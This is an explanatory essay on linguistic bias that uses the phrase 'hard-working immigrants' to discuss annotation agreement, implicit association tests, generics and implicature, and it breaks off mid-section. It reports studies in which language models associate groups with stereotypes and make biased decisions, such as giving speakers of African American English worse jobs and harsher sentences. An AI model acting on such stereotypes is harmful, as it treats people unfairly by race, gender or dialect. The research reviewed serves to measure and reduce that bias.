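# Implicit and explicit bias in language: why readers disagree about which phrases are biased

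## What it means to call a phrase biased

Bias in language is a tilt for or against a social group that shows in how people write and talk about that group. Some bias is stated openly, as in "Immigrants are lazy." Other phrases, such as "hard-working immigrants," are harder to classify because careful readers disagree about whether they are biased.

One reader takes "hard-working", said of migrants, as plain praise that credits them with effort and answers an old insult. *Hard-working* (2023), a web page by the British campaigning charity Migrants' Rights Network, criticises the phrase but notes that colonisers called the peoples they ruled lazy, and accepts that migrant communities would now want to present themselves as the opposite.

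The charity still rejects the phrase. *Words Matter* (2026), its booklet on the vocabulary of migration, argues that the praise sorts people into "deserving" and "undeserving" and places those who cannot work among the undeserving. An American opinion piece, Common Dreams' *It's Time for Democrats to Change How They Talk About Immigration* (2026), similarly argues that a defence of migrants based only on their labour leaves little room for caring about them as people.

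These readers need not disagree about immigrants. The booklet itself says that all migrants are hard-working and have to be, since many cannot claim benefits and live on their wages alone. That is a broader generalisation than anything the phrase states. If the readers agree on the facts, they must disagree about something else, and the word "biased" does not specify what.

### Stereotype, prejudice and bias

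A stereotype is a belief that members of a social group tend to share a trait or behaviour. Prejudice is a negative attitude towards a group or its members. *How Stereotypes Are Shared Through Language* (Beukeboom and Burgers, 2019), a review of psychological research, makes the same distinction between beliefs and expectations on the one hand and feelings on the other. *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) adds discrimination, which means actions that put a group at a disadvantage.

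A stereotype is a belief about a group and a prejudice is an attitude towards it, and a person can have one without the other. A farmer who is convinced that immigrants work harder than locals, and feels only gratitude towards them, has a stereotype without prejudice. A man who is irritated by foreign accents, but could not name one trait he thinks foreigners share, has a prejudice without much of a stereotype.

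Under this definition, the belief can be flattering. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) counts positive and neutral stereotypes as well as negative ones, though some other definitions look mainly at negative sentiment. *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) adds the condition that a society must widely endorse the generalisation. It classes the overgeneralisation "Football players are weak" as an anti-stereotype rather than a stereotype, because the claim runs against what people expect. On that view, whether "immigrants work hard" is a stereotype depends on the society.

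Bias is the hardest of the three terms to define. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias*, defines it as a systematic departure from a norm or a standard of correctness. A loaded coin departs from the standard of a fair coin, and a referee who favours one team departs from the norm of impartiality. Only the referee deserves criticism, so Kelly separates a pejorative sense of the word from an innocuous one. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the innocuous sense. A reviewer of the book raises a problem that matters more for language. If a referee always got one particular rule wrong, equally often against both teams, his errors would be systematic, but most people would call him incompetent rather than biased. The counterexample seems right, and it suggests that bias towards groups must favour or disfavour somebody as well as be systematic.

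Research in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, often defines bias as "skew that produces a type of harm". *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) repeats this definition but acknowledges that the literature often leaves bias ill-defined. Calling something harmful is a value judgement, and *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a critical survey of work on bias in NLP, says researchers must make that judgement openly by stating what is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

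Bias, in the sense these accounts share, is a systematic tilt, for or against a group, away from some standard of how people ought to be described or treated. Readers disagree about "hard-working immigrants" because they apply different standards. Someone who asks only for accuracy and goodwill finds nothing wrong with the phrase. Migrants' Rights Network holds that respect should not depend on economic usefulness, and by that standard the phrase fails even if it is accurate.

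### Four things the charge may be about

Even readers who share a standard for bias can apply it to different things. When they call a phrase biased, they may mean the writer's attitude, what the text says or implies, its effect on readers, or a pattern across many texts.

A phrase alone is poor evidence of the writer's attitude. A campaigner for open borders could write "hard-working immigrants", and so could a politician who wants to deport all immigrants they don't consider hard-working. To tell the two apart, a reader would have to look at what else they have written and done.

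What a text says or implies depends on its wording and context. *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026), a study of discussions on Reddit, pairs sentences that express the same stereotype openly and indirectly. "They are really good at math" states the stereotype, while "Of course she aced the math test" mentions one person and one test, so the reader has to supply the group and the generalisation. A reader can find that implication even if the writer meant the sentence kindly or gave it no thought.

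Corvi and colleagues separate a phrase's effects from its content using speech act theory, the philosopher J. L. Austin's account of what people do by speaking. "Can you pass the salt?" has a wording, a purpose (to make a request) and an effect (someone passes the salt). Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping as a kind of speech act and harm as one of its effects. They designed the scheme for text from language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its advantage is that an assessor can judge an output without first deciding whether the model has attitudes.

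The central harm in their account is the entrenchment of a social hierarchy, which they hold happens when a system produces the text, whether or not any reader's beliefs have changed yet. This is hard to check, because an experiment can detect a change in beliefs, but it is much less clear what would count as detecting entrenchment at that moment.

Beukeboom and Burgers use "linguistic bias" to mean a systematic asymmetry in language choice, a pattern across many texts rather than one speaker's anomaly. Reference letters are a well-known case. Researchers distinguish "grindstone" words, such as hardworking and diligent, from "standout" words, such as outstanding and superb; *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* lists both. *Picture an Astronomer* (2025), a set of recommendations for keeping talent in astrophysics, cites several studies in which letters more often describe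 men as standouts, and women as hardworking but not necessarily exceptional. A single letter that calls a woman hardworking is kind, and its praise looks faint only when compared with the praise other letters give to men.

The size of the asymmetry remains uncertain. *Picture an Astronomer* itself acknowledges that the degree of bias is difficult to quantify because studies count words in such different ways. *The Standardized Letter of Evaluation Narrative*, a study of references for medical applicants, found gender differences in only two of sixteen word categories. Letters for women contained more words from both categories, one of which was ability. A claim about a pattern therefore needs a count from the texts it concerns, and a count from another profession or kind of letter is a weak substitute.

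A single sentence can have some of the four without the others. For example, the editor of a small-town newspaper might write, "Hard-working immigrants kept the cannery open this winter."

- **Attitude:** She likes the newcomers and wants them to stay.
- **Text:** The sentence reports what particular people did, and on a natural reading it makes no claim about immigrants in general.
- **Effect:** A retired teacher thinks better of his new neighbours. An immigrant with a bad back, who cannot work, takes the sentence as the price of being welcome.
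- **Pattern:** In the year's archive, immigrants appear in stories about labour and nowhere else, never as parents or goalkeepers or people with opinions about the bypass. No one story shows this.

Someone who defends the sentence because the editor means well, and someone who replies by pointing to the archive, have not contradicted each other.

### How researchers collect and compare verdicts

Researchers train and test bias-detection software on labelled text. To make a dataset, they gather texts, write guidelines on what counts as biased, and ask annotators (people or models that label texts) to apply them. They then settle on a label for each text, hold some texts back for testing, and score a system by how often its answers match the labels. Shejole and Bhattacharyya built their dataset, StereoDetect, largely from sentences in two older collections. They removed unsuitable sentences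 and rewrote others so that each names its target. For example, "The creepy people are usually in the movie business" became a sentence about producers being creepy with coworkers. They took neutral facts from Wikipedia and used the language model GPT-4o to write false statements and some of the anti-stereotypes, which human annotators then checked. Each sentence has one of five labels: stereotype, anti-stereotype, bias, neutral with a group mentioned, or neutral without one. Of the 9,112 sentences, 6,359 are for training a detector, 903 for tuning it and 1,850 for testing it.

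The choice of guidelines and annotators affects the labels. In *Subjectivity in Stereotypes Against Migrants in Italian*, Lo, Stranisci and colleagues deliberately gave three annotators very few instructions for sorting the stereotypes in 1,022 Italian tweets and headlines, which an earlier project had already marked as stereotyped. Each annotator created their own categories. One put "they are nomads" under "Privileged", another under "Different from us" and the third under "Invader".

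*SeeGULL* (2023), a collection of pairs that join a nationality or region to a trait, includes "Cameroonian, hard-working", which is similar to the running example. Two of three annotators from outside the region called the pair a stereotype, and none of three from inside did. If two votes out of three are enough, the label depends on which panel is asked, though six people are too few to establish a difference between regions.

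An annotator who sees only one sentence, without knowing who wrote it, can judge what it says and guess at its effect, but usually can't determine the writer's attitude or whether the phrasing is part of a pattern across texts.

To report how far annotators agree, researchers most often use a statistic called kappa. Raw agreement is too generous, since two people who label at random will match some of the time. Kappa takes that share out:

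kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance agreement, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Suppose two annotators each label 100 phrases as biased or not biased, and they agree on 90. If each marks half the phrases as biased, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for "biased" plus 0.5 × 0.5 for "not biased", or 0.50. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. If each marks only a tenth as biased, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 plus 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), about 0.44.

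| | Each marks 50 phrases as biased | Each marks 10 phrases as biased |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "biased" | 45 | 5 |
| Only one says "biased" | 10 | 10 |
| Neither says "biased" | 45 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 medical trials by whether researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 0.842, but kappa was 0.042 because nearly all the trials had randomised individuals. Zec and colleagues recommend another statistic, AC1, which was 0.881 for the same data.

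Their advice makes sense for measuring how often evaluators agree overall, but it can mislead in studies of bias, where the rare label is usually the one that matters. In the worked example with few biased phrases, the two annotators flagged 15 phrases between them but agreed on only 5. With half the phrases marked, they agreed on 45 of 55. The lower kappa reflects their weaker agreement on which phrases are biased. The medical evaluators had the same problem. One recorded no community trials and another recorded six, so the three never all agreed that a trial was a community trial, and AC1 barely reflects this.

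Kappa therefore depends on the mix of texts as well as on the annotators. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains that kappa tends to be higher when annotators use all the labels about equally often. StereoDetect has roughly equal numbers of sentences under each of its five labels, a balance that is unlikely in ordinary news or conversation. A kappa from such a balanced collection is not comparable with one from everyday text, even if the same people labelled both.

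## Four meanings of explicit and implicit

A bias can be "implicit" in at least four ways. A person can have an association that they don't acknowledge. A text can lead readers to a claim without stating it. A test question can signal that somebody is Muslim, for instance by mentioning daily prayers, without using the word. And a language model can reject a stereotype when a user asks directly, yet follow the same stereotype when it sorts words or recommends people for jobs. The corresponding meanings of "explicit" are an acknowledged attitude, a stated claim, a named group and a direct answer.

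Researchers often move between these meanings without saying so. Many cite the same article, Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji's *Implicit Social Cognition* (1995), which is about how people think. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) cites it when describing implicit bias as unconscious, then tests how language models respond to descriptions of people. *Human vs. Machine Perceptions on Immigration Stereotypes* (Schmeisser-Nieto, Pastells and colleagues, 2024) cites it for a distinction between texts.

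### Attitudes people avow and associations they don't

The simplest way to find out what someone thinks of immigrants is to ask. People may shade their answers, though, or have associations they would never put into words, so psychologists also use indirect measures. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. Leaving out the practice rounds, a version about immigrants and work might go like this:

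1. Words appear on a screen one at a time. The participant presses "e" for words about immigrants and "i" for words about locals.
2. The participant sorts traits in the same way, with "e" for words such as "idle" and "i" for words such as "diligent".
3. The test combines the two tasks. Now "e" serves for both immigrants and idleness, and "i" for both locals and diligence.
4. The groups swap keys, so that immigrants share a key with diligence and locals share one with idleness.
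5. The researcher compares response times. Someone who was faster in step 3 than in step 4 has, on this measure, an association between immigrants and idleness.

The score is relative, so a participant could be faster in step 3 because they link locals with diligence, while having no particular view of immigrants. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual finding that people, even those with egalitarian values, respond faster and more accurately when marginalised groups share a key with negative words.

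Psychologists disagree about how informative an IAT score is. Critics say the test is unreliable because a person who takes it twice can get noticeably different results. This is a serious problem when judging whether an individual is biased, but less so for averages over thousands of people, where much of the noise cancels out. Critics also question whether people with higher scores discriminate more, and Bai and colleagues, whose work builds on the IAT, acknowledge that the findings are mixed.

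"Implicit" is also sometimes used to mean unconscious. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of research on language models, describes the IAT as a measure of "subconscious associations". But the IAT measures response times, which can only show that two ideas are linked. A participant may know that he links immigrants with idleness, and be ashamed of it. Bai and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They write in their introduction that implicit biases tend to be unconscious, but warn in their discussion that measuring something indirectly does not show whether it is conscious. The warning seems right, and it is a good reason to define an implicit association by the behaviour that reveals it, without reference to awareness.

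### What models answer and how they associate

Bai and colleagues adapted the IAT for language models. They started with GPT-4, a leading model when they ran their tests in 2023 and 2024, which looked unbiased on direct questions. A question from one standard set might describe two unemployed people of different races and ask which one didn't work hard enough to keep their job. When the text gave no evidence either way, GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that there was not enough information.

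Their indirect test is a prompt with a list of words and an instruction to write one of two labels after each. Given fourteen school subjects and the labels "girl" and "boy", GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven subjects, five of them humanities, and "boy" after the other seven, five of them sciences. The score is:

bias = share of "girl" subjects that are humanities + share of "boy" subjects that are sciences − 1

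Here the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. A score of 1 means the model sorted every word according to the stereotype, 0 means no bias in either direction, and −1 means it sorted every word against the stereotype. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. On one list, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

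Later work with the same method found a similar split. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some implicit bias shrinks when models reason before they answer.

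These scores don't necessarily show that a model is disposed to treat anyone worse. The prompt forces a choice between two labels, and the model could be sorting the words by which pairings it has learnt are common in English. Bai and colleagues also don't regard zero as the ideal score, because a model without the association might be unable to recognise a stereotype. Their preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), called the measure "LLM Implicit Bias". The published article uses a better description, "LLM Word Association Test".

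A model's decisions matter more than its associations, so Bai and colleagues also tested decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. When a single prompt contained both tests, the odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.7 times higher for each one-point rise in the association score. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the decisions closely mirror the word lists, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, and GPT-4 had sorted the words just before it decided. The stereotyping also decreased when they asked about one person at a time. GPT-4 agreed in 91% of cases that a female student should study science.

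Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for bias inside three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. They found a pattern of internal activity that tracked the model's estimate of a user's expertise, then changed only the user's stated race, gender or income. The pattern often shifted even when the reading level of the model's answers barely changed. The shifts did not always match familiar stereotypes. One model gave high expertise scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

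### Groups that a test names and groups it signals

Whether a test names a group is separate from whether it uses a direct question about the stereotype. A prompt to sort words under "black" and "white" names the groups but measures the association indirectly. Other prompts use names such as Julia and Ben, so the model also has to infer the group.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, signalled race through dialect alone. They gave models pairs of texts, one in African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream") and one in standardised American English ("I am so happy"), and compared the adjectives the models associated with each speaker. When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-4's top five adjectives were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant.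 For speakers of the dialect, the top five were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. In hypothetical decisions, the models also gave speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death.

A dialect can suggest class or education as well as race, and a model might be biased against any non-standard English. Hofmann and colleagues tested this and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against departures from standard English could explain the results.

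Vedula and colleagues extended the idea to customs and appearance. They adapted existing questions about people from two named groups, such as whether an old man or a younger one has trouble remembering things. Their version calls the people "Person A" and "Person B" and gives each a cue, such as wrinkles or smooth skin. If the text contains no evidence about the answer, the model should decline to choose. The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the answers lean towards the stereotype.

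| | Correctly declined, group named | Correctly declined, group signalled | Bias, group named | Bias, group signalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open-weight models (mean) | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The open-weight models showed about six times as much bias when the text only signalled the groups. The three closed models, whose parameters are not public, stayed near zero on average, although Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 on questions about caste. Vedula and colleagues tested the closed models on only 600 items and used the smaller, cheaper versions of their makers' models.

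The bias score multiplies how often a model answers when it should decline by how strongly those answers lean towards the stereotype. The open-weight models answered 13% of the time when the text named the groups and 73% of the time when it signalled them. Dividing the mean scores by these shares gives a lean of roughly 0.4 in both conditions, which means about 70% of the answers fitted the stereotype. This suggests that most of the sixfold gap comes from the models answering more often, and little of it from a stronger lean in their answers. The calculation is approximate because the published figures are averages over several kinds of group.

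Another result supports the same conclusion. When Vedula and colleagues added fairness instructions and five worked examples to the prompt, the open-weight models declined correctly 89% of the time, and mean bias fell to 0.06. Caste was the exception, at 0.23. It seems that naming a group makes these models cautious, while signalling it usually doesn't. Which explanation is right should matter to a developer choosing a remedy, though it may not matter to someone who receives a stereotyped answer.

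This caution also has drawbacks. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two models refused more requests when users said they were Black. The models refused almost no requests written in dialect, though their answers to these were less sanitised.

Benchmarks also differ in whether they treat names as explicit or implicit signals. Vedula and colleagues treat them as explicit, since some of the questions in their comparison set identify people by name. Wagh and Srivastava (2025), in *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not*, use names as implicit cues in a different benchmark, also called ImplicitBBQ. A question about Mohammed and Miriam would be explicit in Vedula and colleagues' benchmark and implicit in Wagh and Srivastava's. In the latter, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points on sexual orientation but rose by 2.4 on religion. One of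 the cues for sexual orientation, a man "who attended with his husband", is close to explicit.

Vedula and colleagues chose their cues by asking 110 annotators which group, if any, each of 140 candidate cues brought to mind. They kept the 60 that had substantial agreement, and dropped race because none of its cues reached that level. This makes the test cleaner, but it removes the cues that people would disagree about.

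### The writer's mind and the words on the page

For a phrase such as "hard-working immigrants", the most important distinctions are whether the writer's attitude is explicit or implicit and whether the text's claim is explicit or implicit. Any combination of the two is possible.

| | The text states the claim | The reader has to infer the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The writer avows the attitude** | A man who openly dislikes immigrants writes, "Immigrants are lazy." | A speechwriter who tells his friends that immigrants are lazy writes, "Some of us still get up in the morning." |
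| **The writer has the association but would disavow it** | A tired reporter types, "Immigrants are best suited to simple work," and is horrified when a colleague reads it back. | A teacher who believes her pupils are equally able writes that a refugee's daughter did "surprisingly well" in maths. |

The speechwriter knows he is prejudiced and hides it on purpose, as politicians who use coded language do. Calling his sentence "implicitly biased" is correct if "implicitly" describes the wording, but wrong if it suggests that he is unaware of his prejudice.

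The teacher's comment shows why readers cannot determine a writer's state of mind from a text alone. "Surprisingly well" could have been written by a teacher who despised refugees, by one with an association she had never noticed, or by one who was thinking only of the six weeks of school the girl missed with a broken leg. Even a reliable IAT score would not show what led the teacher to write that particular sentence.

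### Whether annotators agree on what is implicit

Even if annotators can't know what a writer was thinking, they can try to judge whether the text states a stereotype or leaves the reader to infer it. Schmeisser-Nieto, Pastells and colleagues had three annotators mark whether each of 5,349 Spanish tweets, taken from conversations about hoaxes involving immigrants, contained a stereotype. When they found one, they also marked whether it was implicit and whether a reader needed the earlier messages to understand it. In one tweet, the writer says they have paid social security for more than 38 years and it would have been smarter to become "an illegal". Two of the three annotators found a stereotype in that tweet.

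The table gives the published agreement for each question and adds two columns calculated from those figures. The last column shows how often a second annotator also answered yes when one annotator did.

| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa | Chance agreement | Second annotator also says yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tweet contain a stereotype? | 89.3% | 0.75 | 57% | 83% |
| Does the reader need earlier messages? | 89.0% | 0.48 | 79% | 54% |
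| Is the stereotype implicit? | 85.6% | 0.15 | 83% | 23% |

Kappa for "implicit" was only 0.15, partly because annotators rarely used the label. These figures imply that they used it in only about 9% of judgements, so they would have agreed 83% of the time by chance, barely less than the 85.6% observed. But rarity doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Annotators judged that a reader needed context in only about 12% of cases, yet kappa for that judgement was 0.48. When one annotator called a stereotype implicit, another agreed less than a quarter of the time, as the last column shows.

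Some of that disagreement may be about whether a tweet contains a stereotype, rather than whether the stereotype is implicit. By majority vote, 21% of the stereotyped tweets were implicit, so a rate of 9% suggests that the calculation covered every tweet and counted those without a stereotype as "not implicit". If so, an annotator who saw no stereotype in the social security tweet would count as disagreeing with one who saw an implicit stereotype.

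Annotators using the same guidelines agreed more in other languages. Schmeisser-Nieto, Cignarella and colleagues (2024), in *Stereohoax*, report kappas for implicitness of 0.54 in Italian and 0.64 in French. They attribute the gap partly to the subjectivity of the task and partly to the data, because most of the Spanish stereotypes were explicit, while 70% of the Italian ones and 89% of the French ones were implicit. This mix could matter a great deal, because if nearly every stereotype in a collection is implicit, annotators who agree that a tweet contains a stereotype will almost always agree that it contains an implicit one. The Spanish annotators had to pick out a minority of implicit stereotypes, which is a better test of whether people can tell the two kinds apart. The French team had also adjusted its criteria after early disagreements, which makes the results harder to compare.

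Under the guidelines, a stereotype is implicit if the reader must infer it and explicit if the message expresses it openly. If a tweet contains several stereotypes and one of them is explicit, the whole tweet is labeled explicit, so the label doesn't show whether the tweet also contains an implicit stereotype.

*Criteria for the Annotation of Implicit Stereotypes* (Schmeisser-Nieto, Nofre and Taulé, 2022) gave annotators a more detailed list of linguistic signs of implicitness and tried it on a corpus of 1,911 sentences. Agreement varied by criterion and was higher when a sentence met several. *Implicit Stereotypes* (Schmeisser-Nieto, Ricci and colleagues) later revised the list and applied it to 332 Italian tweets with implicit stereotypes. The table shows how many tweets met each criterion by majority vote. All the examples are translated from Italian, and one comes from a second collection,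 of comments by school pupils.

| Criterion | Example | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | "The school bows to Islam: vinegar is banned from canteens" | 34 | 0.05 |
| Figure of speech | A rhetorical question about what fool would take "one of these" into his house | 35 | 0.36 |
| Irony or sarcasm | "Such nice people they bring in" | 43 | 0.41 |
| Humour or joke | "I wonder if he said: 'Food no good'" | 3 | 0.05 |
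| Extrapolation from individuals to a group | "Typical of Southern Italy" (school comment) | 42 | 0.02 |
| Command or exhortation | "Shoot him like in China" | 45 | 0.46 |
| Entailment or evaluation | "They will be out or free soon" | 212 | −0.09 |

These kappas are recalculated from the article's vote counts. The article reports higher values, such as 0.45 for entailment or evaluation, which match a kappa rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the usual scale, annotators agreed moderately about commands and irony, which tend to leave visible signs in a sentence. On entailment or evaluation, by far the most common criterion, they agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

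The definition of that criterion helps to explain why. In logic, one sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Implicit Stereotypes* treats "They will be out or free soon", a reply to a hoax claiming that immigrants had raped and murdered a girl, as entailing that immigrants escape punishment. The reply doesn't entail this in the logical sense, because the writer might think that the courts are soft on everyone. To find the stereotype, the reader has to draw on the thread, work out who "they" are, and generalise from them to immigrants as a group. The criterion doesn't specify how much a reader may add before the stereotype becomes the reader's own.

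The list has barely been tested on flattering stereotypes. The *Stereohoax* guidelines allow for them, but tweets about hoaxes rarely contain any. In the Italian study, annotators could also mark tweets that present immigrants as an economic resource, for example as people who do the jobs that locals don't want. Of the 332 tweets, 33 got that label, each from only one of the three annotators.

"Hard-working immigrants" would be hard to classify under these criteria. The adjective states the trait openly, so there is no irony, joke or metaphor to decode. But the phrase could refer to particular immigrants or to immigrants as a whole. In the first case, a reader who takes it as a claim about immigrants in general is extrapolating. In the second, the phrase comes close to stating the stereotype outright. An annotator has to choose between these readings before applying the criteria.

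## How a phrase conveys a stereotype it does not state

The phrase "hard-working immigrants" makes no claim by itself because it is only part of a sentence. The rest of the sentence can show whether the writer means some immigrants or immigrants in general, but many sentences leave this open. Philosophers and linguists have tests that help separate what a sentence states from what it assumes or suggests.

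### Sentences about a whole group

A generic is a sentence that generalises about a kind without specifying how many members it covers, such as "Immigrants work hard." One immigrant who doesn't work hard is enough to disprove "All immigrants work hard", but not the generic, which is therefore much harder to refute.

Generics vary greatly in how many exceptions they allow. In *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground*, Haslanger (2010) repeats some puzzles from the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie. People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% do, but reject "books are paperbacks", although more than 80% are. They also accept "birds lay eggs" but reject "birds are female", although only female birds lay eggs.

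Leslie argues that generics express a very basic way of generalising, in which people attach a notable property to a kind. Some generics describe what a good example of the kind is like ("tigers have stripes"). Some warn of a danger, and a few cases are enough to support these if the other members of the kind seem disposed to the same thing. Others only report what is common ("barns are red"), and people find these less natural. If Leslie is right, a hostile generic can need less evidence than a flattering one. A handful of crimes can make "immigrants are dangerous" sound true to someone who already suspects other immigrants of being dangerous. Hard work is not a danger, so "immigrants work hard" has to fit most immigrants, or people's idea of a typical immigrant.

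Grammar alone doesn't identify a generic. Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025), in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, compare "Birds lay eggs" with "Birds are singing outside my window", which has the same kind of subject but is about particular birds. Replacing the noun with a broader one helps to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. If immigrants are waiting outside the town hall, then people are waiting outside the town hall. But if immigrants work hard, it doesn't follow that people work hard, because that is a generalisation about a larger group.

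Generics can also lead people to believe that members of a group share a hidden nature that causes their traits, which psychologists call essentialism. In the experiments that Rhodes and colleagues review, children looked at a picture book about invented people called Zarpies, with a new Zarpie and a new trait on each of its 16 pages. Some children heard "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs" and others heard "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs." The pictures were the same, but the children who heard generics were more likely to think that Zarpies were born with these traits and that other Zarpies would share them. Similar experiments found the same effect in adults, and it lasted at least several days.

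A speaker might hope to prevent this by giving an outside cause, as the Migrants' Rights Network booklet does when it says that migrants have to be hard-working because many cannot claim benefits. In one experiment, children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because somebody teaches them to paint it. Those who heard this as a generic still essentialised Zarpies more than those who heard it about a single Zarpie. *Social Kind Generics and the Dichotomizing Perspective* (Fraker 2023) describes a more encouraging result. Children who learnt that Zarpies speak loudly, and also that they live in a land of giants, were more likely to explain other Zarpie habits by their surroundings. These results are compatible because an outside cause can weaken the inference to a hidden nature while the generic form still strengthens it.

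The evidence is weaker for adults, who pay more attention to a sentence's content. In another experiment that Fraker describes, adults who heard "Vawns have freckles on their feet" inferred that something inside Vawns caused the traits they shared. Adults who heard "Vawns believe the sun is their god" expected Vawns to have a lot in common but didn't infer an inner cause. Working hard seems closer to a belief than to freckles, so an adult could accept "immigrants work hard" as a generalisation without thinking that immigrants are born diligent.

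### What a speaker can take back

Haslanger argues that a generic conveys a claim about a group's nature without stating it. The claim enters the common ground, which is what people in a conversation take for granted. One of her examples is "Women have noses", which is true but odd because it suggests that something about women in particular explains why they have noses. A natural reply is "Yes, well, humans have noses", which corrects the suggestion without disputing the fact. Someone could answer "Immigrants work hard" in the same way, by saying "Well, people with rent to pay work hard."

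A speaker can add an unstated claim to the common ground by implicature or by presupposition. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, and hearers infer it from what the speaker said and left out. The philosopher Paul Grice, who developed the idea, imagined a reference letter for a philosophy student that does not discuss philosophy. In Haslanger's version, the letter is mostly about the student's handwriting, and the reader infers that the student is a poor philosopher.

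The usual test for an implicature is whether the speaker can cancel it without contradiction. "Some of the immigrants at the cannery work hard" suggests that others don't, but the speaker can cancel that suggestion by adding "in fact, they all do". By contrast, "All the immigrants at the cannery work hard, but some of them don't" is a contradiction, because the speaker withdraws something the sentence stated.

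A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "Immigrants have stopped being lazy" presupposes that they used to be lazy. The test for a presupposition is whether it remains when the sentence is turned into a denial or a question. "Immigrants haven't stopped being lazy" and "Have immigrants stopped being lazy?" both take the earlier laziness for granted. Anyone who answers the question yes or no accepts that assumption, so someone who objects to it has to challenge it instead of answering.

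Some words carry a suggestion as part of their meaning. In "She's an immigrant, but she works hard", the word "but" implies a contrast between being an immigrant and working hard. Grice's example was "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave", which presents bravery as a consequence of being English without quite saying so. He called these suggestions conventional implicatures. The cancellation test doesn't detect them, because a speaker who adds "but I don't mean there's any contrast" sounds confused.

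Haslanger is unsure whether the claim about a group's nature is an implicature or a presupposition, but she treats it as an implicature. Two tests support her choice. A speaker can deny the claim without contradiction, as in "Immigrants work hard, but only because they can't claim benefits", and the question "Do immigrants work hard?" doesn't presuppose that anything about their nature makes them do so.

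Hearers can also block the suggestion by rejecting the whole sentence, even if the facts seem to support it. Haslanger recommends this for "women are submissive." It works badly for praise, because someone who replies "No, they don't" to "Immigrants work hard" sounds as if they are calling immigrants lazy. They need a longer answer, like the one about rent.

Fraker thinks that generics about social groups mainly convey a contrast between groups. In later work, Haslanger argued that generics also suggest that things ought to express their natures. But in Fraker's example, an uncle who says "poor people are lazy" at a family reunion is suggesting that other people are different, and surely isn't recommending laziness to the poor. Fraker derives the contrast from two of Grice's norms of conversation, which are to give as much information as the exchange requires and to be relevant. If children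 in general were good at math, there would be no reason to say "boys are good at math," so the hearer infers that girls are not, or are less good at it.

Kramer and colleagues tested this kind of inference with two invented groups. Some Twiggums moved to the mountains and renamed themselves Zuttles. Participants heard either "Zuttles like pears" or "this Zuttle, Dax, likes pears", then said whether Twiggums like or hate pears. Those who heard the generic sentence were much more likely to say that Twiggums had the opposite trait, whether the trait was flattering or unflattering. The question may have exaggerated the effect, because participants had to choose between liking and hating and knew nothing else about what Twiggums like. People who hear "immigrants work hard", by contrast, usually know some locals and may have firm views about how hard they work.

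### Three readings of "hard-working immigrants"

An adjective before a noun can narrow down which people the speaker means, or it can describe the whole group. Linguists call the first use restrictive and the second non-restrictive. *Non-restrictive modification*, a university teaching page, illustrates the difference with "dirty cop", which Americans usually take to mean a corrupt kind of police officer. The page compares this with a similar Chinese protest slogan, which some people who shouted it may have meant as a claim that the police are bad, and others as anger at the bad ones.

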